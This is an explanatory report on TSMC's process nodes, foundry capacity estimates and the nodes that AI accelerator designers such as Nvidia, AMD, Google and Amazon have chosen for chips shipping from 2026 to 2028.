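# Process nodes for AI accelerators around 2028: the two-nanometre class, foundry capacity and compute supply

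## What a process node is and how wafers become AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a processor for the arithmetic that trains and runs neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best-known examples. The companies that design these chips send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly all of the most advanced accelerators. TSMC builds many copies of a design on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies and joins the working dies to memory in a package.

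A process node is a named generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as "3 nm" or "2 nm". Each generation fits more transistors into the same area and lets them switch using less power, so a wafer on a newer node can provide more computing power. How much compute the industry can add in 2028 therefore depends on which nodes accelerator designers use by then and how many wafers foundries can process on them.

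### Node names and node families

Until the 1990s the number in a node's name roughly matched a length on the chip, usually that of the gate, the electrode that switches a transistor on and off. It no longer does. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET*, put the gate lengths of leading-edge transistors at 10 to 20 nm. Density does not follow the number either. If "3" and "2" were lengths, a 2 nm chip would hold 2.25 times as many transistors per unit of area as a 3 nm chip, but TSMC claims 1.2 times the logic density for N2P, an improved version of its 2 nm process, over N3E, a widely used version of its 3 nm process.

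The node number gives the order of process generations within one company. It is a poor guide to how TSMC's 2 nm process compares with Samsung's or Intel's, and it doesn't indicate how many wafers a company can make or how many of the dies on them work.

A node's name can also mislead about where one generation ends and the next begins. TSMC sells a "4 nm" process, N4, but N4 is a refinement of the 5 nm process, N5, and follows compatible design rules, so a customer can move a design across without starting again. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of chip production, therefore counts Nvidia's B200 and B300 accelerators as N5-family chips, although the trade describes them as 4 nm. The change from "N" to "A" can mislead in the same way. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail* explains that TSMC has moved from counting in nanometres to counting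 in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A16 stands for 1.6 nm. But in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei named A16 alongside N2P as an extension of the N2 family; the next full generation is A14.

| Family | Members | Transistor | Power wiring | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N5, N4, N4P, Nvidia's 4N and 4NP | Fin | Front | 2020 |
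| N3 | N3, N3E, N3P | Fin | Front | 2022 |
| N2 | N2, N2P, N2U | Nanosheet | Front | Fourth quarter of 2025; N2U in 2028 (plan) |
| N2 | A16 | Nanosheet | Back | 2026 (plan) |
| A14 | A14, A13 | Second-generation nanosheet | Front | 2028; A13 in 2029 (plan) |
| A14 | A12 | Second-generation nanosheet | Back | 2029 (plan) |

The start dates for N5, N3 and N2 come from TSMC's list of its processes, and the plans for N2U, A13 and A12 come from its April 2026 announcement (TSMC, 2026). The time between full generations has grown from two years between N5 and N3 to about three between N3 and N2.

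### Gate-all-around transistors

The table's third column shows the larger of two changes that set the 2 nm class apart. A transistor is a switch in which current runs from a source terminal to a drain terminal through a strip of silicon called the channel, and a voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. In TSMC's N5 and N3 families, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers it on three sides. The gate has little control over the base of the fin, where it joins the silicon below, so some current leaks through even when the transistor is off. This leakage gets worse as the gate gets shorter.

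In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel completely, leaving no side open. The manufacturer builds the channel as a stack of very thin horizontal sheets, which TSMC calls nanosheets, and fills the gaps between them with gate material. The gate's full control of the channel reduces leakage and lets the transistor switch at a lower voltage. This matters for accelerators because power and heat limit them as much as area does. Samsung adopted the structure for its 3 nm generation in 2022, and N2 is TSMC's first node to use it.

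It is also harder to make. Koch and Patel point out that there is no direct line of sight to the underside of the sheets, so the manufacturer cannot simply coat them from above and has to rely more on atomic layer deposition, a slow technique that grows a film one atomic layer at a time on every exposed surface. This kind of complexity raises costs. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that a given amount of monthly wafer capacity costs substantially more to build for N2 than for N3.

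### Power from the back of the wafer

The second change concerns wiring. On a conventional chip the transistors sit at the bottom, and signal wires and power lines share the layers above them. Current must pass down through all these layers to reach the transistors, and resistance along the way lowers the voltage. Engineers call this loss IR drop because it equals current (I) times resistance (R). A chip that draws 700 watts at 0.8 volts carries 875 amperes, so even a tiny resistance causes a noticeable drop in the supply voltage.

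With backside power delivery, the manufacturer finishes the transistors and signal wires, turns the wafer over, thins it and builds the power lines on the other face. This frees room for signals on the front and shortens the current's path, as EDACafe (2024) explains in its account of A16. Intel adopted the technique first and uses it in its 18A process, which also has gate-all-around transistors. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, connects the back-side lines directly to each transistor's source and drain. EEDesignIt's *TSMC Unveils 1.6nm Process Technology* describes this as more complex than Intel's approach and says TSMC left the technique out of N2P because of the expense.

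TSMC originally planned to introduce backside power with N2P but moved it to A16, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*. The technique requires a thinned wafer, which spreads heat less well. This is awkward for the chips that gain most from better power delivery. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* notes that designers also have to put in extra work, though by EDACafe's figures 86% of the standard cells (the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip) can move from N2P to A16 unchanged.

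TSMC offers front-side and back-side power delivery in parallel, so a smaller node number does not necessarily mean the newer back-side wiring. A16 and A12 use back-side power, but A14, which comes a year before A12, does not.

### From wafer start to sale

Production begins when a blank wafer enters the factory, which is called a wafer start. Machines then lay down thin films, print patterns on them with light, and etch away what the patterns leave exposed, layer after layer. For the finest layers, the factory uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines use. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. EUV can print a pattern in one exposure that would otherwise need several, which saves steps and sharpens the result.

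Foundries do not publish how long a wafer spends in the factory, but a common rule of thumb is a day to a day and a half per patterned layer. An advanced chip has about 80 of these layers, so its wafer takes roughly three to four months.

The later stages are better documented. Epoch AI assumes that testing the dies on the finished wafer, a step called sorting, and cutting them apart take one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight weeks more. Epoch uses 10 weeks, within a range of 8 to 14, for the total time from finished logic wafer to sale.

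Packaging connects the logic die, which does the calculating, to its memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies and comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. In TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Accelerators need it because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). This step cannot start without HBM, so a memory shortage delays the packaging of finished logic dies. HBM also uses a small amount of logic capacity, because the bottom die of a stack can be a logic chip. TSMC lists such base dies among the uses of its 3 nm process.

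Together, these stages take about half a year from wafer start to sale. Accelerators sold in 2028 will come mostly from wafers that foundries finish between late October 2027 and late October 2028, having started them three to four months earlier. An estimate that multiplies 2028's wafer capacity by chips per wafer therefore includes some chips that will be sold in 2029.

"Wafers per month" is ambiguous for the same reason. If a factory starts 5% more wafers each month than the month before and each wafer takes four months, it finishes about 18% fewer wafers in a month than it starts. Epoch AI derives its logic wafer totals from TSMC's revenue, so it counts those wafers when TSMC ships them. It counts packaging when a chip enters the line, because analysts state packaging capacity that way.

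The 10-week figure is typical, but individual products can differ greatly from it. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch thinks Nvidia likely meant them for Chinese customers once export rules allowed. Making them had used wafers, memory and packaging capacity months before they could bring in revenue.

### How many accelerators one wafer gives

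To turn a number of chips into a number of wafers, Epoch AI uses a short formula. Written so that it covers packages with more than one logic die, it is:

wafers needed = (chips × logic dies per chip) ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. The formula for logic wafers includes packaging yield because a failed package usually wastes its good dies and its HBM.

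Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has a single logic die of 814 mm². The outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, which leaves a disc 294 mm across with an area of about 67,900 mm². Dividing by 814 gives 83 dies, but those that would overhang the edge are lost. A standard correction subtracts π × diameter ÷ √(2 × die area), here about 23, and leaves 60 whole dies. With an illustrative die yield of 60%, 36 of them work. With a packaging yield of 95%, 34 become finished accelerators, so a million H100s would need about 29,000 wafers.

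Die yield is the main uncertainty in how many chips a wafer produces. Epoch AI gives a usual range of 50% to 85% at advanced nodes, which works out to 28 to 48 H100 chips per wafer. Its yield range for mature CoWoS packaging, 95% to 99%, changes the result by little more than one chip.

Large dies have lower yields than small ones because defects fall roughly at random across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A 60% yield on an 814 mm² die implies about 0.06 defects per square centimetre, and at that density a 100 mm² phone processor would yield 94%. Chipmakers reduce the loss by building in spare circuitry. Nvidia sells the H100 with some of its processing blocks switched off, so a die with a fault in one of those blocks can still be sold.

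A lithography machine cannot print a die much larger than the H100's in one exposure, so designers build bigger accelerators by putting several dies in one package. If each accelerator uses two dies of that size, a wafer supplies enough for 17 accelerators, half as many as with one die each. TSMC plans a CoWoS package for 2028 with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. At the yields above, one wafer would supply enough compute dies for only three or four of these packages. A forecast that counts "chips" across several years therefore adds together quite different products, so wafers or computing power are safer units.

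### Production start, first launch and majority use

News about a node usually gives the date the foundry begins volume production. Two later dates matter more for compute: when the first accelerator on the node launches, and when most accelerators shipped use it. These dates can be years apart.

Even the start of volume production is not a precise milestone. A foundry first runs a trial phase called risk production. TSMC plans risk production of A14 for 2027 and volume production for 2028, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC dates N2's high-volume manufacturing from the fourth quarter of 2025, but the revenue figures did not list N2 separately for that quarter or the next. N2 reached 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*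 (2026), 8% in the third. N3 accounted for 33% and N5 for 28% in the third quarter, according to the transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on the October 2026 call.

While the wafers were in the factory, TSMC's inventory rose from 74 days' worth at the end of 2025 to 80 and then 87 in the next two quarters, which the company attributed largely to N2. It fell to 82 days in the third quarter as shipments grew.

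Accelerators take longer to appear, partly because of design work. TSMC said in January 2026 that customers now engage with it at least two to three years ahead. Semiconductor Engineering notes that phone chips have usually come first on a new node, probably in part because a small die is much more likely than an 800 mm² one to be free of defects while defects are still common. N5 entered production in 2020, and Nvidia announced the H100, made on a version of N5, in 2022. N3 entered production in 2022, but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described the move of Nvidia's accelerators to 3 nm, with the Rubin generation, as upcoming. A16 may break the pattern, since it suits large, high-power chips better than phones. EEDesignIt expects products on it in 2027, a year after production starts.

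A new node takes even longer to account for most accelerator sales. Epoch AI estimates that the B300, an N5-family chip, made up 63% of Nvidia's accelerator sales by units in the fourth quarter of 2025, five years after N5 entered production and three years after N3 did.

An A14 wafer started in July 2028 would reach a buyer as an accelerator around the turn of the year, so A14 can add very little to 2028's compute, whatever its yield. The N2 family's contribution is harder to predict. By the end of 2028, it will have been in volume production for three years. When N3 had been in production that long, Nvidia was still selling mostly N5-family chips. Designers could well adopt N2 faster than Nvidia adopted N3, and their product plans are the best evidence on whether they will.

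## TSMC's own roadmap and growth targets to 2028

Chip designers can adopt a node only as fast as TSMC builds factories for it. The company describes its plans mainly at its spring technology symposium and on quarterly investor calls. It publishes dates, percentage gains and growth rates, but not its monthly wafer capacity for each node. All such capacity figures come from journalists and analysts, or from calculations based on TSMC's growth rates.

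### Dates and stated gains

*TSMC and the Race for 2nm Capacity* (Nenni, 2026) reports that TSMC claims N2 is 10% to 15% faster than the 3 nm generation at the same power, or uses 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. At an engineering conference in December 2024, the company claimed 15% more speed or 30% less power, and more than 1.15 times the density, according to Koch and Patel.

A chip designer can use N2's full speed gain, its full power saving, or part of each. If an accelerator used the full speed gain, a wafer of N2 would do roughly 27% to 32% more work than a wafer of N3 (1.10 or 1.15 times the speed, multiplied by 1.15 for density), and each square millimetre would draw about 15% more power.

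A16 adds power delivery from the back of the wafer. In April 2024, when it announced the process, TSMC promised 8% to 10% more speed than N2P at the same voltage, or 15% to 20% less power at the same speed, with up to 1.10 times the density. Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* describes A16 as a process for high-performance computing products that need dense power delivery. TSMC uses that category for data centre and PC processors, among which accelerators draw the most power.

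TSMC expected volume production of A16 in the second half of 2026, according to 魏's March 2026 article *台積電A16產能塞爆 傳輝達Feynman為此改設計*. In September, TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) described A16 only as "production-ready" in that period. Journalists use these terms loosely, so the change may mean nothing, but a process can be ready months before it produces customers' wafers in volume. In October, prepared remarks by TSMC's C.C. Wei, transcribed by 张, covered N2, N3 and A14 but gave no date for A16. TSMC is unlikely to make many A16 wafers before 2027.

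In July 2026, TSMC gave the same ranges of speed and power improvement for A14 over N2 as for N2 over N3, along with close to 20% more density. It had reached nearly 90% yield on a 256-megabit block of on-chip memory in an internal test chip. Such a block is far smaller than an accelerator's logic die, so its yield is a poor guide to an accelerator's yield. A13, due a year after A14, will shrink A14 designs to 97% of their length and width, saving about 6% of the area. Customers will be able to carry over their A14 designs.

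### What TSMC has said about N2 and N3 capacity

TSMC builds its large sites in phases, each roughly a complete factory. At the 2026 symposium, senior vice president Cliff Hou said that five N2 phases, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung, would increase production at once during the year. The company had never done this with a new node. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) notes that, with two sites, contamination or an earthquake at one would not stop all N2 production.

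Hou also gave two growth figures, reported in Chinese by 董 in *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*. N2's wafer output in its first year would be 45% higher than N3's in its first year, 2023. N2 capacity would grow at a compound annual rate of 70% from 2026 to 2028.

For the older nodes, the symposium figure was capacity growth of 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. 董 applies this figure to N3 alone, while Tom's Hardware applies it to N3 and N5 combined. The combined version is almost certainly right, because N3 entered production only at the end of 2022 and so had almost no capacity in the base year. Press estimates also put N3 capacity at the end of 2026 at three times its level at the end of 2023, which is growth of about 44% a year. At 25% a year, combined capacity would triple over five years.

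In October 2026 Wei added that the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027, 张 reports. This is hard to reconcile with Tom's Hardware's reading of the symposium target as 70% growth every year. Two years of 70% growth would multiply capacity by 2.89. If capacity more than doubles in 2027, growth in 2028 would have to be below 45%, unless TSMC now expects to beat the target it gave in the spring.

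### Capital spending and new fabs

TSMC has repeatedly raised its planned spending. It guided to $40–42 billion for 2025, according to 業績會第一現場's summary of the October 2025 call, *台積電2025Q3業績直播(即時傳譯)*. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year. It raised the range to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October, Focus Taiwan reports. In July, TSMC allocated 70% to 80% of the money, or $42–51 billion, to advanced processes, and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and similar work.

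Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC spent $40.64 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To reach the bottom of its range, TSMC would have to spend at least $19 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $15.7 billion in its largest quarter so far this year. If it falls short, late equipment deliveries are a more likely cause than reduced spending plans, since Huang described equipment supply as tight in October.

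TSMC gives no spending figures for 2027 or 2028. Huang has said only that spending over 2026–2028 will be significantly higher than over the previous three years. 张 cites 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Much of that money would pay for fabs that produce wafers after 2028, because a fab takes years to build and equip.

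TSMC said in April that it had historically stopped adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target. Demand for AI chips led it to make an exception for N3 and add three new fabs. In October it added another in Tainan. In *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, Liu took this as a sign that the company expects strong demand to last for years.

| Site | Nodes | Start of volume production |
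|---|---|---|
| Fab 20, phases 1 and 2, Hsinchu | N2, A16 | Increasing output in 2026 |
| Fab 22, phases 1 to 3, Kaohsiung | N2, A16 | Increasing output in 2026, phases 2 and 3 in the second half |
| Fab 22, phase 4, Kaohsiung | N2 family | No date given |
| New fab, Tainan | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Fab 21, phase 2, Arizona | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Further new fab, Tainan | N3 | First half of 2028 |
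| Second fab, Kumamoto, Japan | N3 | 2028 |
| Fab 25, phase 1, Taichung | A14 family | Under construction; A14 starts in 2028 |
| Fab 21, phase 3, Arizona | N2, A16 | Later this decade |

The N3 dates come from the October call, and the rest from Tom's Hardware's account of the symposium. Tom's Hardware listed construction in Kumamoto as stalled, while Wei said in October that the plan was going smoothly. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives 2 nm as the process for the second Arizona fab, but TSMC's own statements consistently give 3 nm.

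TSMC is converting N5 production lines to N3, which is a quicker way to add N3 wafers. Tom's Hardware reports that N3 can reuse 85% to 90% of the machines N5 needs. Each conversion reduces N5 output, though, and N5-family chips still made up most of Nvidia's accelerator sales at the end of 2025.

Almost all N2 wafers will come from Taiwan through 2028. In January 2026 TSMC told investors that a significant share of future 2 nm capacity would be in Arizona and that Taiwan would remain the main base, according to the machine-translated summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment by $100 billion to $265 billion, but Wei declined to give a schedule. Talks about using part of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, are at an earlier stage.

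### Press estimates of wafers per month

Estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity changed several times during 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) puts capacity at the end of 2025 at 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for N2 and 120,000 to 130,000 for N3. In mid-September, the Korean report *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) gave figures from the expansion plan that TSMC had reportedly shared with suppliers.

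| Published in 2026 | Source | N2 family, wafers a month | N3, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 魏 | 200,000 in 2028, of which A16 up to 40,000 | None given |
| April | Nenni | 80,000–100,000 at end of 2026, some estimates up to 140,000; about 200,000 by 2028 | None given |
| April | TrendForce | Nearly 100,000 at end of 2026 | 180,000 at end of 2026, raised from 150,000 |
| After the symposium | Tom's Hardware | About 90,000 at end of 2026 | None given |
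| 7 September | TrendForce | More than 400,000 with N3 by 2028 | 180,000 early in the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 14 September | 정 | 90,000 at end of 2026; 110,000 in mid-2027 | 180,000 at end of 2026; 210,000 in mid-2027 |
| 28 September | 董 | 120,000 at end of 2026 | Nearly 180,000 in the fourth quarter of 2026; 200,000–210,000 in 2027 |

The table's sources are less independent than they seem. TrendForce's April article and 董 both relay *Economic Daily News*, and 정 relays *United Daily News*, which belongs to the same Taiwanese group. Both newspapers mostly cite unnamed people in the supply chain, so the matching figures of 180,000 N3 wafers may come from one or two original sources. Nenni, who repeats several of the N2 figures, says reports of fully booked capacity are nonsense to anyone who knows how wafer agreements work.

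Two reports published two weeks apart put N2 capacity at the end of 2026 at 90,000 and 120,000 wafers a month. 董 attributes the higher figure to Apple, Nvidia, AMD and others raising their bookings by 10% to 20%. But a fab can't install enough machines in a few weeks to add 30,000 wafers a month. The earlier estimate was 90,000 to 100,000, and raising it by 10% to 20% gives 99,000 to 120,000, so the new figure may simply be the top of the old range plus the largest increase in orders. The same article also claims that TSMC will reach its 2027 target two years early, which can't be true of a figure for the end of 2026. The 120,000 figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

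TSMC's revenue offers a partial check on the capacity estimates. Wafers accounted for about 85% of the company's $122.4 billion revenue in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's figures, so N2's 8% share of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about $3.2 billion. TSMC doesn't publish prices, but at $30,000 per N2 wafer it would have shipped about 35,000 a month. These wafers entered the fab three to four months earlier, so the result fits a line running at 30,000 to 40,000 a month at the end of 2025 that had not grown much by spring. Third-quarter revenue can't confirm the year-end estimates, because wafers started in December 2026 will not ship until spring 2027. At the same price, 90,000 wafers a month would bring in about $8 billion a quarter and 120,000 about $11 billion, so TSMC's results for the second quarter of 2027 should show which estimate was closer.

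### From a growth rate to a number of wafers

Calculating output from a growth rate requires a base. Tom's Hardware estimates the 2026 base by starting from the roughly 60,000 wafer starts a month that N3 reportedly reached at the end of 2023 and adding TSMC's 45%, which gives 87,000, or roughly 90,000. But by 董's account, Hou compared output over a whole first year, while 60,000 is the monthly rate at the end of one. The calculation therefore works only if N2 output rises through its first year in the same pattern as N3 output did.

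Hou's growth rate of 70% a year gives quite different levels for 2028 depending on the 2026 figure used, and the table shows three versions. The middle row is based on an assumed steady climb during 2026 from 35,000 wafers a month to 90,000 or 120,000.

| Base for the 70% growth | Base level, wafers a month | Years of growth | Result, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2026 | 90,000–120,000 | Two | 260,000–350,000 at the end of 2028 |
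| Average capacity during 2026 | 62,500–77,500 | Two | 180,000–225,000 on average during 2028 |
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 30,000–40,000 | Three | 150,000–195,000 at the end of 2028 |

The press figure of about 200,000 for 2028 matches a yearly average and looks low only next to the year-end calculation. Hou's target can be read at least as naturally as a yearly average, because companies usually plan and report capacity by the year and Wei spoke of annual capacity in October. The base in the last row is less likely, since 董 gives the period as 2026 to 2028.

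The number of fabs TSMC has named also makes the highest figures less likely. Tom's Hardware expects TSMC to concentrate N2-family production in six phases in Taiwan, plus an Arizona phase that opens later this decade. The six Taiwan phases would each need to process 43,000 to 58,000 wafers a month to reach a total of 260,000 to 350,000, but only about 33,000 each to reach 200,000. In its first year, N3 reached 60,000 wafers a month from two or three phases, or 20,000 to 30,000 each. Older phases can process more. Four dedicated phases producing 180,000 N3 wafers a month would average 45,000 each, though some of those wafers come from converted N5 lines. TSMC would probably need more N2 phases than it has named to far exceed 260,000 wafers a month. It may well build them, since it plans 13 logic and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years.

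Extrapolating from N3's history gives a similar estimate. N3 capacity roughly doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the two years after its first full year. If N2 capacity also doubled over the equivalent period, from a base of between 90,000 and 120,000, it would reach 180,000 to 240,000 at the end of 2028. N2 could grow faster, because TSMC no longer stops adding capacity when it reaches a target and demand is stronger than it was in 2024.

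Optimism may explain part of the remaining gap. TSMC gave the 70% target to customers who worry about shortages and could take some designs to rival foundries, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. It also has a reason to be cautious, because an idle fab is very expensive. Wei told analysts in July that he marks down customers' requests because "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC also sent its own staff to check that American data centres are being built and will have power.

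Wei's October statement about 2027 narrows the range less than it seems to, because he could have meant either capacity to start wafers or finished wafers. If he meant capacity to start wafers, more than doubling the 2026 average implies an average of at least 125,000 to 155,000 wafers a month in 2027 and, with steady growth, about 160,000 to 190,000 at the end of the year. That is well above 董's figure for the market's earlier expectation for 2027, 110,000 to 140,000. If he meant finished wafers, the 2026 base is much smaller, because wafers started in the last months of 2026 come out in 2027. The lines already running in December 2026 could then double annual output without further expansion.

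### How earlier targets have held

TSMC has kept its dates best when introducing new nodes in Taiwan. In October 2025 it planned to start volume production of N2 by the end of that year, and it did. Its 2026 spending plan proved too low, as did the earlier press estimate for N3 at the end of the year. However, nobody outside TSMC can yet confirm that N3 has reached 180,000.

TSMC's record is weaker on overseas fabs and new features. In December 2022 it planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026. In January 2024 it delayed the opening to 2027 or 2028, and it now plans to open the fab in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than the date it gave in April 2026. TSMC changed the plan for its second Kumamoto fab from a 7 nm-class process to N3 before the fab was finished. It also moved backside power from N2P to A16. Given this record, the N2 phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung deserve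 more confidence than the Kumamoto date, and N2P deserves more confidence than A16.

TSMC's multi-year growth rates have no comparable record, because the company doesn't publish the wafer counts needed to check them. Press estimates therefore have to supply both the forecasts and the figures used to test them.

### The capacity that matters for 2028's accelerators

Accelerators sold in 2028 will come mostly from wafers started between July 2027 and July 2028, because about half a year passes between wafer start and sale. Capacity around the end of 2027 is therefore the best single guide to 2028 supply. The estimates differ most on capacity at the end of 2028, which mainly affects supply in 2029.

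The press expected the N2 family to reach 110,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2027, while one year of 70% growth from the end-2026 estimates would give 153,000 to 204,000. Estimates for N3 are 200,000 to 210,000. N3 will therefore probably still be the larger family when TSMC starts the wafers for 2028's accelerators, although the highest estimates for N2 are close to those for N3. Phone and PC processors will also use some of the capacity of both families.

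魏 reports A16 capacity of 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, a tenth of the N3 estimate. Capacity would grow to 40,000 during 2028, but many of the extra wafers would come too late for that year's sales. Of the new N3 fabs, the first one in Tainan should be running well before July 2027 if it opens on time, and Arizona can contribute its early output. The other Tainan fab and Kumamoto will add little to accelerator supply before 2029.

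## The nodes that accelerator designers have chosen for 2026 to 2028

A foundry's capacity limits how many chips its customers can order, but the customers choose the node for each chip two to three years ahead. Designers therefore chose the nodes for most of 2028's accelerators in 2025 and 2026.

Designers announce launch dates and performance more readily than process details, so much of the information about nodes comes from analysts and journalists. The widest survey is *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. It described all the main accelerator families as moving to N3 during 2026, with only AMD going further and putting some dies on N2.

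### Nvidia

Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300, uses 4NP, a member of the N5 family. Its successor, Rubin, uses N3P, as does Vera, the CPU that Nvidia pairs with Rubin. Chiam and colleagues add that the switches linking the GPUs have also moved to 3 nm. A rack of Rubin systems therefore takes more N3 wafers than its GPUs alone require.

Rubin's first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud already run Rubin racks, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

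Nvidia planned to follow Rubin in 2027 with Rubin Ultra, which puts four GPU dies in one package. *Nvidia durmuyor*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, places Rubin Ultra on TSMC's 3 nm process (N3), like Rubin. The date is less certain. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted in July that Nvidia had called its roadmap intact without addressing rumours that the new Kyber racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. If the rumours are right, more of Rubin Ultra's sales will fall in 2028, making that year's output more dependent on N3.

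In November 2026, Nvidia announced another 2028 product, Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific simulation. It will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores, the small units that calculate in parallel. The current Rubin has 28,672, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers a package with four dies. Rubin HPC almost certainly uses 3 nm too, because it belongs to the Rubin family.

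In 2025 Nvidia unveiled Feynman, the generation after Rubin, for launch in 2028. Press reports consistently place it on A16 but differ on when customers will get it. 张 puts its arrival in the second half of 2028, while DonanımHaber puts the start of volume production in that period. The Korean outlet Chosun Biz, as relayed in 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片Feynman將於輝達GTC大會亮相 全球首款採用台積電1.6奈米製程* (2026), expected production from 2028 but deliveries possibly as late as 2029 or 2030. Wafers started in the second half of 2028 will mostly become 2029 sales, so Nvidia could launch Feynman on schedule and still add very little to 2028's compute.

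### AMD

AMD's MI350X, launched in 2025, uses N3. The next generation, the MI400 series, has N2 compute dies. Its main data centre chip is the MI455X, which AMD sells in a 72-chip rack called Helios.

Helios is on schedule. In July 2026 AMD said the racks were in full production and would ship within months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* (2026) reports from a speech by AMD's chief executive that production shipments began in September and that AMD expects output to grow into the first half of 2027. Volumes are still small. AMD says Meta has installed its first Helios racks and is testing them before a wider deployment.

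AMD said in January 2026 that it would launch the MI500 series in 2027 on a 2 nm process. AMD's accelerator line therefore has the clearest path of any large line to using only 2 nm compute dies by 2028.

### Google, Amazon and the other designers of custom chips

Google reached N3 before Nvidia did. The seventh generation of its TPU uses N3E and was already in production during 2025.

Sources disagree on which node Google's eighth-generation chips will use. Chiam and colleagues keep them on N3, whereas TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Tight Amid Mobile, HPC Demand* relays a claim by Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that they will use 2 nm. The newspaper expects Google to adopt 2 nm in the third quarter of 2027, but Chiam and colleagues expect the first eighth-generation chips in 2026, so the 2027 date better fits a later chip or a later variant.

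Amazon's Trainium3 uses N3P. TSMC began processing its wafers in early 2026 to support a large increase in output in the second half of the year. In December 2026 Amazon raised the performance targets for Trainium4 and said the first servers would start running in the second half of 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026). 聯合新聞網's *亞馬遜自研AI晶片效能佳 台鏈沾光* (2026) reports that TSMC is Amazon's main foundry and that Trainium4's development is well ahead of schedule.

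*Commercial Times* reports that Trainium4 will use a 2 nm process and that Amazon will adopt the process in the fourth quarter of 2027. That date fits Amazon's schedule only if it refers to the chip's launch. If it refers to the first wafer starts, a 2 nm Trainium4 could not reach a data centre before the second quarter of 2028.

Amazon will also keep selling Trainium3 after Trainium4 arrives. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside customers from 2027. Amazon is adding a companion chip, Trainium3SR, in the first half of 2027. In the combined system, Trainium3 reads the user's input and Trainium3SR generates the reply, so each sale of Trainium3SR creates demand for Trainium3.

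Microsoft announced its Maia 200 in January 2026 and said TSMC makes it on a 3 nm process. Meta's accelerator, MTIA, is also moving to N3, at much lower volumes, according to Chiam and colleagues. Meta will also buy a custom version of AMD's Instinct GPU, so some of its custom silicon may be made on N2.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that TSMC would make OpenAI's first chip, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom, on a 3 nm process. That October, OpenAI and Broadcom said they would start installing racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. A programme that long will probably use more than one node.

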